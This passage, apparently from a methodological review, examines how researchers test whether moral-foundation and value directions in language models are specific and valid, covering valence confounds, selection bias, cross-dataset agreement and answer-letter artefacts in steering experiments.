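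An effect of topic can also look like an effect of morality in a causal test. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues replaced the activity of a few hundred neurons that responded differently to moral pairs and other norms. This lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9 per cent and left the other pairs almost unchanged, as expected if the neurons encoded morality. But when the same procedure was applied to the twins in Llama-3.2-1B, the preference fell by 5.9 per cent for the moral members and 5.4 per cent for the others. The neurons mostly responded to the situation, such as an unfastened seatbelt, rather than to the moral standard.

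Valence can also return even when the builder contrasts moral phrases with other norms. Liga and colleagues computed a category direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the non-moral phrases from that of the moral ones. Both sides contained equal numbers of better and worse versions. Adding the direction to prompts ending in "is a matter of" made moral words more probable, as intended. But adding it to prompts that asked for a verdict without saying "morally" made every kind of evaluation more negative in all 14 models. Moral phrases often mention harm even in their better versions, as in stealing medicine for a dying child. To avoid this negative tone, a builder needs to include descriptions of kind and generous acts that mention no harm, and match them with equally pleasant non-moral texts.

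### Six moral directions and a missing valence control

The good-versus-bad results don't apply directly to directions for moral relevance, which come from contrasting moral sentences with neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson measured how similar the directions for six foundations are and found an average cosine of 0.26 at the eighth layer of OLMo-2 1B.

That number means little without a comparison to other concepts tested the same way. The six non-moral directions described earlier, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when built with individually matched neutral texts, which the moral sentences also had. The probes still classified all six concepts perfectly at their best layer. With one shared set of neutral texts, the average cosine was 0.53, twice the moral figure, even though the six directions had no moral content in common.

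Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the shared part of the moral directions is specific to morality relative to this set of non-moral concepts. The comparison rules out the training procedure as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the overlap is specific to morality. Tense, topic and grammaticality have no common theme, so there was little reason to expect their directions to overlap. The six moral foundations do have a common theme, and directions for six illnesses or six sports might overlap for the same reason.

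Valence is the most obvious theme the foundations could share. Moral sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" tend to be more emotionally charged than their neutral partners. If each of the six directions had a cosine of 0.51 with unpleasantness and they had nothing else in common, their average cosine with one another would be $0.51^2 = 0.26$, the observed value. The non-moral set could not show this effect, because only one of its six concepts, sentiment, is about pleasantness, so no two of its directions share that theme.

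Reblitz-Richardson names the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral texts with matched neutral partners, but does not run it. One version would use six kinds of misfortune, such as illness, storms, hunger and lost property, with 40 pairs for each. The most informative measurement would be the average cosine between the misfortune directions and the moral ones. Unpleasantness could account for all the similarity among the moral directions if this average were also about 0.26, but for very little of it if the average were near 0.

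The control matters even more for directions computed as differences in means. At the first layer, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.41 when Reblitz-Richardson computed them this way, compared with 0.22 for the probes. A difference in means keeps more of whatever the six contrasts share, so if they share unpleasantness, the directions will contain more of it.

### Selection bias and the mirror-image control

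A specificity test can also mislead if the builder used the same data to choose what to test. Builders usually try several layers, tokens or features and keep the one that best separates moral texts from the comparison set, so part of its advantage will be luck.

Suppose the true ratio of moral to non-moral share is 1 for all 512 heads in a model. If each measured ratio has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ten highest will average about 1.5. On new pairs, the same ten heads would average about 1. Liga and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in sparse autoencoder features. Two of their early analyses suggested that the top features were about 18 and 20 times as responsive to moral content as to non-moral content, but these ratios fell to 1.9 and 1.5 once the group accounted for the selection.

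Testing on new pairs removes bias due to chance, but not a second source of bias. Any two groups of texts affect a model somewhat differently, so heads chosen because they matter for one group will tend to matter more for that group on new pairs too. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. This doesn't show that the 210 heads are specific to morality, because comparing etiquette pairs with aesthetics pairs might divide the heads in much the same way.

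The mirror-image control measures this bias by repeating the search for heads that favour non-moral content. Liga and colleagues chose ten heads on half of the moral pairs and measured how much they favoured moral content on the other half, then did the same for non-moral content with the non-moral pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the two ratios were 1.04 and 1.01, so neither set of heads favoured its own kind of content by much. Without it, they were 0.99 and 1.12, which if anything favours the non-moral norms.

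Liga and colleagues also ran a more aggressive search, choosing the heads whose moral share most exceeded their non-moral share. On new pairs, the ratio of the two shares was 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt. The reverse search reached 1.6, and searches for heads that separate two of the non-moral norms from the other two reached 1.7. The moral result was therefore no larger than the differences found among non-moral norms. Without these comparisons, a ratio of 1.7 on new data would look like strong evidence of moral heads.

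The same control works for concept directions. Someone who picks the layer where a fairness direction best separates fairness from etiquette should test that layer on new texts, then repeat the whole search for an etiquette direction. If the etiquette direction is just as specific, the result shows that the two sets of texts differ, but not that there is anything special about fairness.

Results can vary greatly between layers, and reporting only the best layer hides this. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues found that posts labelled with a foundation had a lower median score than the social-norm baseline, the reverse of the correct order, in 33 per cent of layers, averaged over the five foundations. In the instruction-tuned version, the figure was 4 per cent.

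### If moral judgement is part of general evaluation

General evaluation may not be a rival to the moral concept, because moral judgement may just be evaluation applied to how people treat one another. Psychologists disagree about whether this is true of humans. Elliot Turiel, in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), distinguished moral from conventional wrongs by how serious people consider them, how generally the rule applies and whether the rule depends on an authority. Jonathan Haidt, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), instead treated moral judgement as part of a broader capacity for evaluation. Liga and colleagues take no side, and experiments on language models can't settle how people judge.

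The objection is strong when the question is how a model works. If a model uses the same mechanism to judge cruelty and rudeness, a cosine of 0.9 between the two directions reflects that shared mechanism rather than a measurement error. Subtracting the shared part to get a "purely moral" direction would remove most of what the model uses to judge cruelty.

It is much weaker when someone uses the direction as a measure. A researcher who compares politicians' moral criticism needs a speech about a minister's cruelty to score higher than one about the minister's poor arithmetic, regardless of how the model produces its judgments. If the two speeches score the same, the direction measures criticism in general and should be named accordingly. Two separate scores might work better, one for whether the text concerns a moral matter and one for whether it approves or disapproves. The results on twins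 suggest that the first score is feasible, at least for short, clear phrases.

Builders who want to claim that a direction is specifically moral could use Turiel's criteria to make another comparison set. They could write one sentence about a moral wrong, such as hitting a classmate, and one about a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school, then add to each that the school allows it. On Turiel's account, permission excuses the pyjamas but not the hitting. A direction for moral wrongness should therefore score the hitting sentence high with or without permission, while a direction for rule-breaking should score both sentences lower once the school allows the act.

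## Checking agreement across datasets, methods and theory

Every set of texts has its own sentence formats, typical lengths and frequent words. A direction can reflect these even after the builder has balanced the keywords and tested rival concepts, because the same person or model usually writes both the training pairs and the tests. One way to check for this is to compare the direction with one built from texts someone else wrote for the same concept.

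### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations, for this purpose. A researcher measures several attributes, or traits, with each of several methods and correlates every set of scores with every other.

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Reliability: does a repeat give the same result? | Convergent validity |
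| Different traits | Real relations between the traits, plus effects of the method | Real relations between the traits |

If the measures are valid, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even those made by a single method. Courtesy failed this check in the 1934 data on schoolchildren, where classmates' ratings of courtesy agreed far more with their ratings of honesty than with another test of courtesy.

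*EviDial* (2026) reports the desired pattern for nine symptoms of depression and five assessment protocols. Scores for the same symptom correlated .74 on average across protocols, while those for different symptoms correlated .31 within a protocol. Low correlations between different traits are not enough without high correlations for the same trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared psychological profiles from a word-list program with profiles that a language model extracted. Scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average, and those for different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper interprets the weak correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them, but random scores would also correlate weakly.

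One can apply the matrix to concept directions by treating concepts as traits, independently written datasets as methods, and cosines as correlations. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) similarly cautions that scores for racial and gender bias in word embeddings may correlate only because both tests use the same procedure.

### Six moral foundations in two datasets

Reblitz-Richardson published most of the numbers for such a matrix but did not arrange or interpret them as one, so the analysis below goes beyond the paper. Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-in-means directions from two datasets in OLMo-2 7B, a larger version of the model in the earlier experiments. The first dataset is the 240 minimal pairs, each with a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. The second is 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes, five per foundation, chosen because survey respondents had most reliably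 assigned them to the intended foundation.

| Foundation | Cosine between its two directions |
|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 |
| Care | 0.19 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.07 |

Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets have an average cosine of 0.16. Directions for different foundations within one dataset are much more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 in the pairs and 0.62 in the vignettes. A loyalty direction from the vignettes is therefore typically closer to a fairness direction from the vignettes than to a loyalty direction from the pairs. The courtesy ratings show the same pattern.

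Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines between datasets as evidence that the directions reflect the model's representations rather than artefacts of one dataset. The cosines are clearly above chance, since random vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. But a general representation of wrongdoing or unpleasantness could produce this agreement even if the directions captured nothing specific to loyalty or care.

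A simple model shows what the numbers can establish. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of four parts at right angles to one another. One part is common to all the moral directions in both datasets, one belongs to the foundation in both datasets, one is common to all directions from the same dataset, and the last is everything else. Let $G$, $T$, $M$ and $E$ be their shares of the squared length, and assume that these are the same in both datasets. The expected cosines are

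$$\text{same foundation, different datasets} = G+T \approx 0.16$$

$$\text{different foundations, same dataset} = G+M \approx 0.52$$

$$\text{different foundations, different datasets} = G$$

The 0.52 is the average of 0.41 and 0.62. Subtracting the first line from the second gives $M-T \approx 0.36$, so the dataset's share is at least 36 per cent and the foundation's is at most 16 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson does not give the third cosine, which is needed to calculate the exact shares.

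| Third cosine, $G$ | Foundation, $T$ | Dataset, $M$ | Everything else, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

If $G$ is near 0, all the agreement between datasets is specific to the foundations. If it is 0.16, the loyalty pairs agree with the loyalty vignettes no more than with the sanctity vignettes. Anyone with the 12 directions can compute the 30 missing cosines in seconds and check whether each direction's closest match in the other dataset is the one for the same foundation. Random one-to-one matching would get all six right with probability 1/720.

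### Could noise or the set-up explain the pattern?

The neutral texts may explain some of the similarity within each dataset. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted a shared neutral baseline, and in the earlier experiment with non-moral concepts, that subtraction was enough to make unrelated directions look alike. This similarity would still be an effect of method, but of the subtraction rather than of how the moral texts were written. If both datasets used the same baseline, the subtraction would also raise the cosines between datasets, and 0.16 would overstate their agreement.

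The figures also come from different layers, layer 8 for the averages within each dataset and layer 12 for the cosines between datasets. This matters little for the vignettes, because their average is at least 0.42 at every layer, but Reblitz-Richardson gives only the layer-8 average for the pairs.

The most obvious weakness is that each vignette direction comes from only five moral texts. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high average similarity between the six directions, 0.62, to this small sample, but independent noise in each foundation's five vignettes would make the directions less alike. Noise in the baseline is a more likely cause. So is the vignettes' common format, in which someone sees another person do something wrong, if the neutral texts lack it.

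Noise could also explain the low agreement between datasets, and psychologists have a standard correction for this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies it to ratings of language models' behaviour. For directions, the correction is

$$c_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{c_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two directions. A direction's reliability is the cosine one would expect between it and a direction built from fresh texts of the same kind.

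Reblitz-Richardson did not measure reliability for these directions, but the matrix gives a lower limit. The vignette directions for different foundations have a cosine of 0.62, so noise that is independent between them can make up at most 38 per cent of their squared length, and their reliability is at least 0.62. The same reasoning gives at least 0.41 for the pairs. The corrected agreement between datasets is then at most $0.16/\sqrt{0.62\times0.41}$, or about 0.32, which is still below the uncorrected similarity within either dataset. A small sample therefore can't explain the dataset effect, but it could hide agreement that is specific to a foundation, because most of the vignettes' remaining 38 per cent may be noise.

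Builders can look for this specific agreement by subtracting the average of a dataset's six directions from each of them. A similar step in *EviDial*, subtracting each participant's average, lowered the correlation between different symptoms from .31 to −.07 but left the same-symptom correlation at .62. After the subtraction is applied to directions, only the cosines between datasets are informative, because subtracting the average of six equally similar directions always makes the cosines within a dataset −0.2.

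### Agreement between extraction methods and resamples

The matrix can also treat the way of computing a direction as the method. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson compared trained probes with differences in means, and the two directions for each foundation had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.72, averaged over layers. This is well above the similarity between different foundations within either method, so the directions pass Campbell and Fiske's comparison. But both methods used the same texts, so a keyword that appears on only one side of the contrast would affect both. The agreement mainly shows that the directions don't depend on a quirk of the training procedure.

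A third method, the first principal component of the pair differences, classified texts poorly and had absolute cosines of only 0.07 to 0.26 with the probes. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small number of pairs relative to the number of dimensions. Subtracting the average first, as principal component analysis ordinarily does, may also contribute, because it removes the difference that the pairs have in common.

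Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much each probe direction depends on the particular pairs used to train it. He drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, retrained the probe, and compared the new direction with the original. Over 200 resamples, the average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the layer and foundation. He counts values above 0.80 as stable, and nearly all directions from the seventh layer onwards meet that threshold.

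The standard is less demanding than it seems, because every resample reuses the original pairs. For a difference in means, resampling adds about as much noise as the original sampling did. If $R$ is the reliability, the expected cosine between a resampled direction and the original is about

$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2-R}}$$

A value of 0.80 then corresponds to a reliability of 0.44, and 0.85 to 0.62. A direction that barely counts as stable would have a cosine of only 0.44 with one built from 32 new pairs. The formula is only a rough guide for trained probes, so it is better to split the pairs into two halves, build a direction from each, and compare them.

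### From short sentences to stories

The tests on stories used 300 moral dilemmas, each involving two foundations and paired with a neutral story. For every foundation, the probe directions ranked the dilemma above the neutral story in more than 95 per cent of pairs. The difference-in-means directions did nearly as well, with a low of about 91 per cent for authority. The loyalty and authority probes still failed as classifiers, because their thresholds didn't suit the new texts. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the story format adds 2 to every score, a dilemma that scores 3.5 still ranks above a neutral story that scores 2.5, but the probe labels both as moral.

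The ranking result is weaker evidence of agreement across datasets than it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the short sentences and the dilemmas, so the two sets may share vocabulary. A direction that represents wrongdoing in general could also rank a dilemma above a neutral story, whichever foundations the dilemma involved.

Another analysis by Reblitz-Richardson does test the foundations separately. Reblitz-Richardson computed a new direction from the dilemmas alone for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, such as care against authority, and measured how much of that direction's squared length lay in the plane of two single-foundation directions. Averaged over layers, the share was 9.1 per cent when the plane's two foundations were those in the dilemmas and 3.9 per cent when neither was. The difference of 5.2 points has an interval of 3.7 to 6.9.

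This comparison, which is missing for the vignettes, suggests that the short sentences and the stories share a little content specific to each foundation. That content could be vocabulary. For example, if Claude often used "betrayed" for loyalty in both sets, the directions would agree for that reason. Repeating the analysis with each foundation's typical words removed from both sets would test this.

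### Posts that people labelled

Human labels are a more independent standard than a second set of texts from the same language model. Yu and colleagues applied directions built from vignettes to posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which contains about 61,000 posts that annotators labelled by moral foundation. They kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label and used none of them to build the directions.

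In the seven base models, the separations from the social-norm baseline are small in practical terms. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect, with a median separation of 0.39 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.61, and loyalty was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.56. If the scores in both groups are roughly normal with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the group means would classify about 58 per cent of authority and baseline posts correctly.

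Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues used the same posts to choose the best layer for each model and foundation, and considered only layers where the foundation's posts scored higher than the baseline. They got very similar results with two other measures of separation, but they kept the same layers, so those results don't correct for the selection. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and measuring separation on the other half would correct for it.

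The directions separated loyalty from authority least well. When Yu and colleagues compared posts about one foundation with posts about another, loyalty and authority differed by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations at the best layer in 14 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the separation was 0.07, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. The annotators were confident about which foundation each post expressed, so human readers could evidently make the distinction. A researcher would learn very little from using these directions to compare a party's appeals to loyalty with its appeals to authority.

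Yu and colleagues used the hidden state of each post's last token, which may contain little about a moral claim in the first line, so weak separation on Reddit doesn't show that the directions depend on keywords. Scoring the same posts with a moral dictionary would be the most useful addition. If word counts matched the authority direction's AUROC of 0.61, the direction would have no demonstrated advantage on these posts.

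### Values on Schwartz's circle

A theory that predicts how concepts relate to one another can be used to test many directions at once. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values, such as tradition, power and tolerance, in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions for 20 values reproduce this circle.

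For each value, they sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one meant to be neutral. They subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each direction and computed cosines for all 190 pairs of values. If two values are $k$ steps apart on the circle, the theoretical cosine is

$$T_k = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlation between the observed and theoretical cosines. In the paraphrased version, a language model had reworded every question and both answers.

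| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen, paraphrased | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Rotation towards a contrast direction | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step path through hidden states | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Average hidden state, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
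| Three behaviour-optimised methods | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The first four methods start from differences between hidden states. The behaviour-optimised methods instead optimise a vector to make the model more likely to choose the value-aligned answer. On Qwen, they raised the rate of such choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far below the 9.4 to 11.7 points for the other methods. However, their directions hardly resembled the circle.

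Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that behaviour-optimised methods find shortcuts that change the answer without representing the value. The vectors could also be unreliable, since many vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. Training each vector twice from different starting points would show whether there is a stable direction to compare with the theory.

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between task accuracy and human-like structure. They steered models to judge which of 46 round objects were alike in size or in kind. In Gemma-2-27B, two steering methods had similar accuracy, but the arrangement of objects implied by the model's answers matched the human one better with difference in means (a squared correlation of 0.44) than with the other method (0.10).

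Paraphrasing barely changed the results for difference in means, so the circle probably doesn't come from particular phrases. People had written most of the value-aligned answers and a model had written the neutral ones, but the circle doesn't seem to come from that difference either. However, paraphrasing keeps the topic of an argument, such as protecting forests. If arguments for neighbouring values tend to share topics, words about nature, family or law could produce much of the circle however the arguments are phrased. Researchers could test this by building the 20 directions from word counts and computing the same correlation. This would give a word-only baseline for the geometry, as a word-only classifier does for accuracy.

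Overlapping labels probably contribute too. Many of the arguments are labelled with several values, and compatible values are likely to appear together, so directions for neighbouring values may come from similar texts. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test on a sample in which about half of the arguments had a single label. The correlation for difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The correlation for average hidden states also fell by nearly half in both models, so some of the change may come from which arguments were selected.

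The published p-values, as low as $10^{-13}$, are too small because they treat the 190 pairs as independent, even though each of the 20 values appears in 19 pairs. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the values many times and recompute the correlation each time. The correlation of 0.51 may well still be significant under that test, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the rankings.

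### Do the moral foundations form two groups?

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations protecting individuals resemble one another, as do those binding people into groups. The three studies' results seem to conflict on whether concept directions follow this pattern.

Abootorabi and colleagues found some support for this two-group split. With methods that start from hidden states, cosines within the groups were on average 0.04 to 0.10 higher than cosines between them. Reblitz-Richardson found a difference of almost exactly zero at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. Yu and colleagues instead found fairness, loyalty and authority close together, with care and sanctity each far from the others. In 12 of their 14 models, posts about fairness were closer to posts about authority than to posts about care.

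The studies used different foundations. Reblitz-Richardson included liberty in the individual group. Abootorabi and colleagues left it out, split fairness into equality and proportionality, and counted proportionality as binding. Liberty has a large effect on the result. In the last layer of OLMo-2 1B, its cosine with authority is 0.39, the second highest of all 15 pairs, although the theory puts the two in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson published all the cosines for three layers but did not recalculate the difference without liberty. Doing so gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07 instead of about zero. These values are close to those of Abootorabi and colleagues.

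When liberty is left out, the predicted grouping ranks first or second among the ten ways of dividing the five remaining foundations into a pair and a trio. In the two later layers, the best division groups fairness with loyalty and authority, much as Yu and colleagues found. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a foundation and where fairness belongs.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that clustering paired care with sanctity in 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protection. The published cosines don't support a special link, because care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair in all three layers they cover. Clustering may group them mainly because both are far from liberty, loyalty and authority.

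### What a mismatch with theory can mean

Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a test fails to behave as a theory predicts, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been unable to detect the predicted pattern. The last possibility applies to Reblitz-Richardson's test of the two groups. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had ranked first, and no data could have produced a significant result.

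The theory's prediction is also uncertain for people. Yu and colleagues cite questionnaire research in which the relations among foundations vary between cultures, and Abootorabi and colleagues note that human answers reproduce Schwartz's circle only approximately. A correlation of 0.51 would be more impressive if human questionnaire answers reached 0.6 on the same measure than if they reached 0.95, but neither study of directions reports the human correlation.

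A direction could measure loyalty well and still fail to show the two groups these theories predict. That prediction comes mainly from how people differ, since those who care more about loyalty also tend to care more about authority and sanctity. The cosine between two directions depends instead on how the model represents two sets of texts. It need not represent a story about a deserter and a story about a defiled grave similarly just because the same people would condemn both.

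Agreement with the theory is ambiguous for the same reason. Directions for loyalty and authority might be close because the model represents the two concerns as related, or because both sets of texts often mention soldiers, officers and orders. If the shared vocabulary is the cause, the two directions should be less alike when they are built from texts about friends and schools.

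## What steering results show about a direction's meaning

If a direction represents disloyalty, adding it to a model's hidden states should make the model judge more acts to be disloyal. The model's answer is usually a word, a letter or a number, and a direction can make that answer more likely without changing how the model judges the act. This limits what steering can show, even though it looks like a stronger test than comparing scores because the builder changes the hidden states and observes the result.

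### Three effects that look alike

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a disloyalty direction and asks it whether "She sold the woman's secrets to her rivals" is "A. disloyal" or "B. acceptable". Steering raises the probability of A from 60 to 80 per cent. This increase could have several causes, and each needs its own measurement. The model may now judge the act more harshly. The direction may also make words like "disloyal" more likely in any context, or make the letter "A" more likely because A was the usual answer in the texts used to build it.

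| Effect | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| More concept words | How likely the words are in prompts where they don't fit | "Disloyal" becomes more likely in a text about the weather |
| Shifted answer format | The same question with the letters swapped or the scale reversed | A still gains when it means "acceptable" |
| Changed judgment | The difference between matched acts, in answers without concept words | The model trusts the woman who sold the secrets less, but not a woman who sold her own furniture |

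For a question with two options, swapping the letters gives a rough estimate of the format effect. Let $\Delta_1$ be the change in the log-odds of "disloyal" over "acceptable" with the original letters, and $\Delta_2$ the change with the letters swapped. If the meaning of the answer contributes $J$ and the letter contributes $L$, and the two add up, then

$$\Delta_1 = J + L, \qquad \Delta_2 = J - L, \qquad J = \frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}{2}$$

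A rise from 60 to 80 per cent is a change of 0.98 in log-odds. If the change after the swap is −0.78, then $J$ is 0.10 and $L$ is 0.88, so about nine tenths of the original effect came from the letter. $J$ still doesn't isolate the judgment, because the option contains the word "disloyal" in both versions.

### Moral words and moral verdicts

Liga and colleagues computed a category direction from moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Steering with it had a large effect on words but no matching effect on moral judgment. They added the direction at the last token, in steps equal to its length. One step, added three quarters of the way through the layers, raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points when the prompt ended in "is a matter of".

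The rise in moral words occurred in all 14 models and for every kind of pair, including descriptive pairs about topics such as harvests. The models may have started to treat harvests as moral matters, or the direction may just have made words such as "morality" more likely. The outcome consists of moral words, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A prompt that asks for a verdict gives more information. If the direction made the models treat a phrase as a moral matter, it should affect verdicts on moral pairs more than verdicts on other pairs. But the fall in evaluations described earlier, for prompts without "morally", was not consistently larger for moral pairs. One step lowered evaluations by 5 to 51 per cent of the usual difference between the better and worse versions.

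Steering can lower a model's scores for both versions of an act without changing the difference between them. Suppose a model scores comforting a child at 0.6 and mocking a child at −0.2, and steering lowers the scores to 0.4 and −0.4. Comforting still scores 0.8 higher than mocking. A builder who claims to have changed a moral judgment should therefore report the difference between matched acts as well as the average score. The same caution applies to the good-minus-bad direction, which made judgments of both harvests and cruelty more favourable.

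### Steering that follows the answer letter

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used NormBank to test the effect of answer letters. This dataset labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They showed each scenario to four models with the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and computed difference-in-means directions from the hidden state just before the answer. Each direction pointed from one label to another, such as from taboo to expected.

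Gao and colleagues then kept the directions fixed and assigned the labels to different letters. If a direction represents "expected", it should favour whichever letter now means "expected". If it represents the old answer, it should still favour C. The table gives the change in log-odds for the original target letter and for the target meaning, averaged over the models and the three pairs of labels, with the effect of random vectors of the same length subtracted.

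| Meaning of A, B, C | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the target meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

In the original test, each letter has its original meaning, so the two columns must agree. The change there is 4.63, which multiplies the odds by about 100 and makes the steering look extremely effective. But under all five other assignments, the letters gained more than the meanings did, and under two of them the target meaning became less likely.

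The letters stayed in the same rows in this test, so the directions could have tracked an option's position on the screen. Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed the label's place in its sequence more than its row, though it was weaker with the new labels. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 with A, B and C to 0.28 with X, Y and Z. Much of the effect therefore depended on the particular letters used to build the direction.

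The answer letter had a similar effect to a keyword that appears on only one side of a contrast set. The correct answer was C in every text on the "expected" side, and the hidden state just before an answer contains information about the letter the model is about to write. When Gao and colleagues took the direction from the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98 per cent. Anyone who must extract directions after the options can balance the letters by averaging the results over every assignment of letters to options.

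The effects also depended on the layer. Gao and colleagues scaled all directions to the same length and compared layers using the difference in probability between the two answers. Halfway through the model, the letter effect under the new assignments was 0.065, and their figures imply a meaning effect of about 0.13. Three quarters of the way through, the letter effect was 0.215 and the meaning effect was slightly below zero. Later layers are closer to the output, so a direction taken there is more likely to contain the answer itself.

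Steering sometimes followed meaning more than letters. It did so in Qwen, by 2.20 to 1.55, when the row order and the type of label also varied. It also did so on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, OK or good, under all five new assignments when averaged over the models. Gao and colleagues mostly used earlier layers for that dataset, which may partly explain the result. On NormBank, the models were only 47 to 51 per cent accurate before steering, where guessing would give 33 per cent, but the letters still had the larger effect on the 309 pairs that at least one model had answered correctly under all six assignments.

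A direction built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures can also be confounded by the answers the model gave. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In nearly all their mistakes on contradictions, the models answered "entailment", so the contrast between successes and failures was largely a contrast between the two answers. Steering with one version of this direction, built by principal component analysis, reduced accuracy on true entailments to 44.2 per cent. A moral direction could have the same fault if most of a model's mistakes are wrongs it called acceptable. The builder can check by steering the model on acceptable acts and seeing whether its accuracy falls.

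Free-text tests avoid the answer letters used in multiple-choice tests, but can lead to a different conclusion. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 models. Three language models graded the free-text answers from 0 to 10, and their grades correlated with human scores at 0.93 on 180 answers. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers, but its effect on free-text scores (−0.13 points) was not clearly different from zero. The sycophancy direction did not increase sycophantic choices, but it raised the free-text score by 1.11 points. Multiple-choice results are therefore poor evidence of how steering changes what a model writes, because they can overstate or understate the effect.

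### A loyalty direction on a moral questionnaire

Researchers often test moral directions with questionnaires because they can then compare a model's score on each moral foundation with people's scores. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) used a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that 1,282 Norwegians had answered. The questionnaire has six items per foundation, and each foundation's score runs from 6 to 36.

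Andersen and Dichas built their loyalty direction from a single pair of sentences. One reads, in translation, "I am deeply loyal to my family, my group and my country", followed by a promise never to let them down. In the other, the speaker claims to betray all three without hesitation. Andersen and Dichas averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, subtracted one average from the other, and added five times the difference at layer 15. They then reversed the sign to push the model towards betrayal. The table gives the results for Gemma 4.

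| Foundation | Unsteered score | Change, towards loyalty | Change, towards betrayal | Part that reverses with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 24.2 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +2.35 |
| Authority | 22.1 | +8.4 | +3.3 | +2.55 |
| Purity | 24.7 | +5.9 | +1.6 | +2.15 |
| Care | 34.7 | −7.7 | −4.8 | −1.45 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | −7.8 | −5.0 | −1.40 |

The first push raised loyalty, as intended, but it raised authority more and purity (the questionnaire's name for sanctity) about as much. Some of this might be expected, since people who care more about loyalty tend to care more about authority too. In the Norwegian data, a respondent whose loyalty score is 5.7 points above average would typically be above average by 3.7 points on authority and 1.9 points on care. In the model, authority rose by more than twice the expected 3.7 points, and care fell by 7.7.

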